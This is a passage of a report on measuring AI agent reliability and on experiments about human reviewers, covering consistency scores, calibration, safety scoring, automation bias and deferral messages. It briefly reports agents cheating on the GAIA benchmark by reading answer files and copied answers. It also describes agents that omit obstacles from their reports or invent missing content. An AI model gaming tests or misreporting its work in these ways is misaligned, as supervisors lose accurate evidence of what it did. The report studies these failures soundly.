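Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count late escalation as a failure, alongside choosing the wrong tool and retrying without limit. They consider it reliable behaviour for an agent to stop and hand over when its reasoning is incomplete. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted account. Certain actions would need a person's approval, which the agent could not waive, so this safeguard works even when the agent is confidently wrong.

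### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers handle reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and found four recurring concerns.

| Dimension | Question about the agent | Example from engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Flight-critical software must run deterministically |
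| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Aircraft sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures and vibration |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | US aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

Engineers traditionally express reliability, in the sense NIST uses, as a probability. Rabanser and colleagues offer twelve measures as a working substitute for that probability, because nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent, which tasks it will face or what its normal conditions are. Their tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

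### Working out outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts the same task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for the task is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has a p of 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With five runs, there are only three possible scores:

| Successful runs out of 5 | Score |
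|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The agent's overall consistency score is the average of its scores on all tasks. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and scores 1. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task and scores 0.04. A company could use the first agent for only the six tasks it can do, but the second is unreliable on every task.

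An early version of the paper gave a consistency score of zero to an agent that succeeded in 4 out of 5 runs. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, the original formula overestimated the variation whenever the runs did not all have the same outcome. This made the score negative, and the software raised it to zero. The version published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 uses the corrected formula.

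The corrected score still tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score zero, but in five runs some tasks will come out 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by luck. The agent's expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

A simpler measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every attempt. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has only a 33% (0.8⁵) chance of succeeding five times in a row, although it will almost certainly succeed at least once. Toloka, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, ran 18 models on routine business tasks. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks in all five runs.

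### The other measures

Consistency has three more measures. Two compare the mix and the order of the actions an agent takes on different runs. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. It scores 1 for mix because it used the same kinds of action in the same proportions. It scores 0.5 for order because turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four steps. The third measure falls as the agent's use of resources, such as time and computing, varies more between runs. An agent might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next for an identical request, which makes budgeting very hard.

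Each of the three robustness measures is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. One covers technical faults, one covers changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and one covers rephrased instructions. If rephrasing lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

The predictability metrics are the calibration error, AUROC and Brier score from the start of this reference, applied to the agent's confidence that it completed the task. The safety metrics are compliance, which is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and harm severity, which weights each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on how serious it is.

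### Fifteen models, two sets of tasks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculations or work with files. In the second, the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The main analysis uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

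Removing the faulty tasks matters for confidence as well as accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that rightly reports high confidence looks over-confident. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calibration score was 0.56 on all 50 tasks and 0.77 on the clean ones, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. (Calibration scores here are 1 minus the calibration error, so higher is better.)

GAIA had a different problem in that agents could cheat. A file they could open contained the correct answer, some folder names revealed which test it was, and several agents found the answers on websites that had copied them. The team blocked all three methods before producing the final results.

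The protocol called for five runs of each task. The team also used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and disrupted 20% of the agents' tool calls with timeouts and other errors. After each task, the agent received its full history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team chose self-rating because most customers of these companies cannot see a model's internal probabilities. The rating comes after the last action, so it can help a person decide whether to check the work but cannot prevent mistakes such as a wrong refund.

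### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

The table compares each company's older and newer models. The OpenAI figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the others come from the Google page.

| Models and test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
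| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 47% → 79% | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.74 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 53% → 76% | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59% → 81% | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 72% → 82% | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
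| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60% → 79% | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.89 |

Calibration improved in all five comparisons, but discrimination improved only in the last. This may be partly because agents often repeat the same high confidence score, and the team's printed formula gives no credit for ties. Even if so, the confidence scores would be no more useful.

Gemini 3.5 Flash shows that the improvement in calibration can be of little use. On GAIA, the confidence scores it gave after seeing all its own work earned a Brier-based score of 0.80, where higher is better. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 79%, its average accuracy, after every task. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than it would have by always reporting its own average accuracy (0.844 against 0.837).

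Rabanser and colleagues also drew risk-coverage curves, plotting accuracy instead of the error rate. On τ-bench, most of the curves looked no better than if tasks had been selected at random. The researchers name Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions, and GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 suggests it is another. For the other models, referring low-confidence bookings to staff would catch few more mistakes than referring bookings at random.

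The results on consistency and robustness are also uneven. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, consistency scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions agents take, and from 0.53 to 0.79 for the order of those actions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents handled technical faults well, but the worst-affected agent on GAIA lost about a third of its accuracy when the instructions were rephrased. A model can also be much more consistent on one kind of work than another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

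### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get an excellent overall score. They propose treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard limit.

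This is the right decision, but it does not go far enough, because the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Suppose one agent commits minor violations, weighted 0.25, in 8% of its tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. Another agent deletes customers' records, a violation weighted 1, in 1% of its tasks and scores 0.99. A buyer who compared only these scores would choose the agent that deletes records. The number of severe violations is more informative than either score.

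In the tests, newer models generally broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with violations in about 6% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o judged the violations, and the team acknowledges that using an AI judge creates its own reliability problems.

The test is also far too small to rule out rare disasters. The published scores seem to count three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. An agent that did serious harm in 1% of runs would have a 46% chance of completing 78 runs without doing any.

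### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. According to Princeton, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, averaged over both sets of tasks.

Comparing these ranges directly exaggerates the lag. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and it has little room to rise because 12 of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 on it. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each new model closed.

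| Models and test | Gap in accuracy closed | Gap in reliability closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, GAIA | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro, GAIA | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini Flash, τ-bench | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini Pro, τ-bench | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 48% | 42% |

The lag is clear on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the dashboard. The lag on τ-bench is small, and 26 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion about it. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to mixed results on five tasks, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 to mixed results on six, so the whole improvement comes from one task.

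The test settings may also have affected the results. The team set older models to choose the most probable token every time, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Reasoning models, which include many of the newer ones, do not allow this setting, so some of their inconsistency may come from random sampling. The fault test also looks too easy. In the printed pseudocode, the test software retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of all calls would then reach the agent as failures, which could explain why nearly every model did well.

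The team acknowledges several limits, including the use of only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and passes on the results, and a different one could change an agent's whole profile. The study also predates the newer models Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability could diverge on open-ended tasks in the models of early 2026, but the size of the gap today is unknown.

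### Whether more capability will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from infallible and developers will keep giving them harder tasks. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would not need the separate measurement.

For outcome consistency, the objection starts to apply well before an agent is perfect, because higher accuracy raises the minimum possible consistency. An agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so the agent can still behave quite erratically. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

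The same is not true of discrimination or the severity of harm. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time may report the same confidence when it fails as when it succeeds, and its failures may include deleting a database. The objection is strongest where failures do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Upgrading an agent's model usually helps, but not always. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* found that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor on business workflows, while all 11 other upgrades within a model family brought improvements. About two-thirds of the new failures were unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate ticket, or wrong values written into a record. The model typically did the difficult part correctly and then kept acting. Toloka cannot rule out that an unannounced change in how OpenAI ran the models caused the difference. Even so, a company that upgraded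 its agent without repeating its tests would have been taking a risk. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, instructions or tools, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but unacceptable if it runs unattended.

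### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

People who supervise agents often rely on the agent's final report, which can mislead even if its confidence score is accurate. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a research agent whose web search fails halfway through a task. A robust agent tries another search engine and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle one may treat the error as proof that there was nothing to find, or invent the missing content.

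Failing to report an obstacle is a different fault from poor calibration. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's invoices for the year, but the March file is missing. It adds up the other 11 months and reports the total with 40% confidence. That figure might be perfectly calibrated over many such tasks, but the accountant would not know from it to look for the March file. If the agent reported that the file was missing, she could fix the problem in minutes, even without a confidence score.

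None of the twelve measures directly captures whether an agent reports the obstacles it met. Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without faults, so it does not record whether the agent's report mentions them. An agent that omits an obstacle from its report can also score well on calibration and discrimination. The compliance rules for GAIA prohibit false statements and invented information, but do not explicitly require an agent to disclose what it could not do. A tester could measure such omissions by removing a necessary file from some tasks and counting how many reports mention that it was missing.

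If an agent detected the obstacle but left it out of its report, only the reporting is at fault. This should be easier to correct than poor discrimination, because the record of the agent's work already contains the information a supervisor needs.

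## Experiments on people who are warned that a system is unsure

A warning that an AI system is unsure prevents harm only if the person who gets it then makes a better decision. Calculations of how much work a system can safely take over usually assume that reviewers do as well on the cases it refers to them as they would without the system. In experiments, that assumption often fails.

Doubts about relying on people to take over from automated systems long predate current AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets out of practice, and then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job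 is hardest. Bainbridge recommended regular practice on the plant itself or on a simulator.

A radiologist who saw only the mammograms that software could not settle might lose skill in the same way. Most of the experiments below lasted a single session, which is too short to measure a loss that would take months or years. They measure how people respond immediately when a machine gives or withholds advice.

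### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

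| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This pattern is typical of automation bias. Experience reduced the bias, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

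The table does not show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the team did not test the radiologists without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read. The system was also simulated, and a real one that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

Other specialties show a similar pattern. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% when the software was wrong. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies, though that count depends on how many of the 57 looked for it.

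RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as a remedy. This would help only if people used the probability well.

### Telling people that the machine has referred a case

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take huge numbers of photographs, and about seven in ten contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that sorts the photographs and refers the most doubtful 1% to people. They then asked 198 online participants to judge 80 referred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. (The last two figures are worked out from the published averages.)

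| Message with the photograph | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The machine deferred | 61.9% |
| The machine's guess | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the machine had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Also telling them the machine's guess removed most of the gain.

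Compared with no message, seeing only the machine's guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People relied on the guess more when they were unsure themselves. They also tended to struggle with the photographs that the machine got wrong, so they were often more inclined to rely on the guess when it was wrong.

Hiding the machine's guesses also withholds some correct ones. The researchers chose photographs on which the machine was right half the time. If the benefit of seeing a right guess (5.1) and the harm of seeing a wrong one (8.7) stayed the same, showing the guess would help overall when the machine was right on more than about 63% of referred cases (8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7)).

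A cautious system can easily exceed that figure. The machine in the earlier example, which refers 300 of 1,000 cases, would have been right on 253 of those 300 (84%), so hiding its guesses might do more harm than good. This is only a rough guide. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold across other tasks and levels of expertise, so a hospital would have to test both versions on its own staff.

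### "The model defers to you"

A larger experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them.

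Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so this was a nearly ideal referral system. The table covers only decisions where this system would withhold a prediction.

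| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The increase in missed treatments compared with working without AI was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Missing a needed treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one.

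The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have taken it that way. The predictions remaining on the screen may also have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. This could not happen in the Serengeti experiment because each photograph had only one question. Withholding every prediction when the system is unsure about a patient might avoid the problem, but it would also remove useful advice, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it.

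The rate of missed treatments was 2 points higher with deferral than without AI among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, and 13 points higher among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could explain the difference.

These results complicate Chow's rule, which uses the reviewer's error rate, h, to help set the threshold. That rate can depend on the wording of the referral and on what else is on the screen. Simulations like those of decision referral and CoDoC cannot capture this effect because they use opinions that doctors gave on cases no machine had referred to them.

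### Language models that voice doubt

A chatbot can express its confidence in words, but small changes in wording have large effects on how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

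In a 2023 online experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt.

| Help from the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| Answers without doubt | 63.9% |
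| Half of the answers began with words like "It's unclear, but" | 67.9% |
| Half of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% |

People did clearly better with the first-person wording than with answers that expressed no doubt. The improvement with the impersonal wording was smaller and may have been due to chance. People with no AI still did best.

The researchers added the doubts at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The improvement must therefore have come from people being more cautious overall. Hedges that marked the likely errors might have helped more. When the AI was right, hedging made people less accurate. With the impersonal wording, they answered 94.8% of those questions correctly if the AI sounded sure and 83.1% if it hedged.

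*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people accepted fewer answers because of hedging but were no more accurate.

### What models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty its users recognise. In its experiments, 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the participants could not see. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

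| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A small version of GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

The team then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

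Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one, so their own answers did not improve. People working with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. When participants overruled a model, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%.

This may be why warnings of uncertainty helped more with the medical questions, where people could search the web. A reviewer needs some independent way to find the right answer, such as examining the patient, getting a second scan or knowing more than the system does.

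### Confidence scores that help and confidence scores that mislead

Showing people confidence scores has had similar results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites an experiment in which people accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations and fewer of the low-confidence ones, as the designers intended. Their decisions were no better overall, and they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

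Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that an AI's advice helped people much more when its confidence labels were accurate. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by 2 points when the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

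Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label "calibrated", but they judge calibration answer by answer, according to whether each one was right. In this report's terms, they compared labels that discriminate perfectly with misleading ones. The 20 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a hospital could expect, particularly from systems like the AI agents whose confidence barely separates success from failure.

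There is less evidence on professionals. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a test in which five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing uncertainty scores. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of why the model was uncertain then moved the experts' confidence in the right direction in some kinds of case, but five people are too few to support firm conclusions.

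In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice tended to be unsure, and the AI's assessment was often unstable in the same cases. Showing them this instability might have warned them, but the researchers did not test this.

### Checking less when the system seems sure

Referral can also fail even if people handle the referred cases well, because they may assume that cases without a warning are fine.

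Eye-tracking evidence from mammography suggests that reassurance makes people check less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They were following a wrong suggestion, so the experiment does not show whether flagging some images makes people careless about the rest.

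The medical-question experiment comes closer to testing that, because the AI expressed doubt about only half of its answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people who had seen first-person doubts on other questions were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who had seen impersonal ones. People who never saw any doubt were right on 33.0% of all the questions the AI got wrong. Seeing doubt about some answers therefore did not make people noticeably less careful with the others, and the first-person wording may have made them more careful.

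That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is exploratory and covers one short session with an AI that was often wrong. Someone who has seen a thousand unflagged cases turn out fine may behave differently. People without AI got 64.7% of the same questions right, so confident errors remained a serious problem in every group. A system that decides high-confidence cases on its own therefore needs random checks like those in the English eye screening evaluation.

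### Asking for the person's judgement first

A common safeguard against automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This preserves an independent opinion and gives them practice, which also addresses Bainbridge's worry. But it takes longer, because they have to work through every case in full.

The other drawback is that people may stick to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Explanations then made people more confident but no more accurate.

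Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also read each mammogram before seeing the AI's output. After seeing it, they changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may come from looking twice. If the residents also became more confident in wrong ratings, those errors would be harder to correct. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the concern that people's confidence in themselves may move towards the confidence an AI displays, without any change in their ability.

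Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the machine's advice, so the results do not show whether this order is better than the reverse. Answering first makes most sense where a missed error would have very serious consequences and the reviewer is nearly as good as the machine. Where the machine is much better, as in the 76% example, answering first can lead reviewers to disregard good advice.

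### General warnings and training

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on making people aware of automation bias. Some evidence suggests that such warnings work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples with the help of an AI. Some learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no figure. Warning students about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

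Students judging an invented disease differ greatly from doctors with years of habits. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A warning in a manual is easy to provide and worth having, but a recruiter cannot use it to work out which of 2,000 rankings to doubt.

### Whether human oversight is a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that reviewers often just approve the machine's decision. These experiments strongly support them. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their corrections made the results worse. The people with an AI search engine did worse than those without one. Overloaded reviewers, like the remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, would have even less chance to disagree.

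But several of these experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than a good product would be, which exaggerates the harm of following it. In the medical-question experiment, access to AI answers that expressed no doubt raised accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better system, access would help overall if the system was right more than about 75% of the time. Too little trust is also a problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it.

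The handover experiments show that oversight can be improved modestly. A short notice of deferral improved results by 3.5 points in the Serengeti experiment, but a similar notice to clinicians replaced one kind of error with another. The critics are right about reviewers who lack both the time and the information to reach their own conclusion. For other reviewers, the result depends on details that a developer cannot predict from the model's accuracy.

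A hospital can measure this directly. It could mix old cases with known outcomes into the referred ones, vary the message and compare the reviewers' errors, counting missed illnesses and false alarms separately. Some of the old cases should be ones the system got wrong with high confidence, and the reviewers should see these without a warning.
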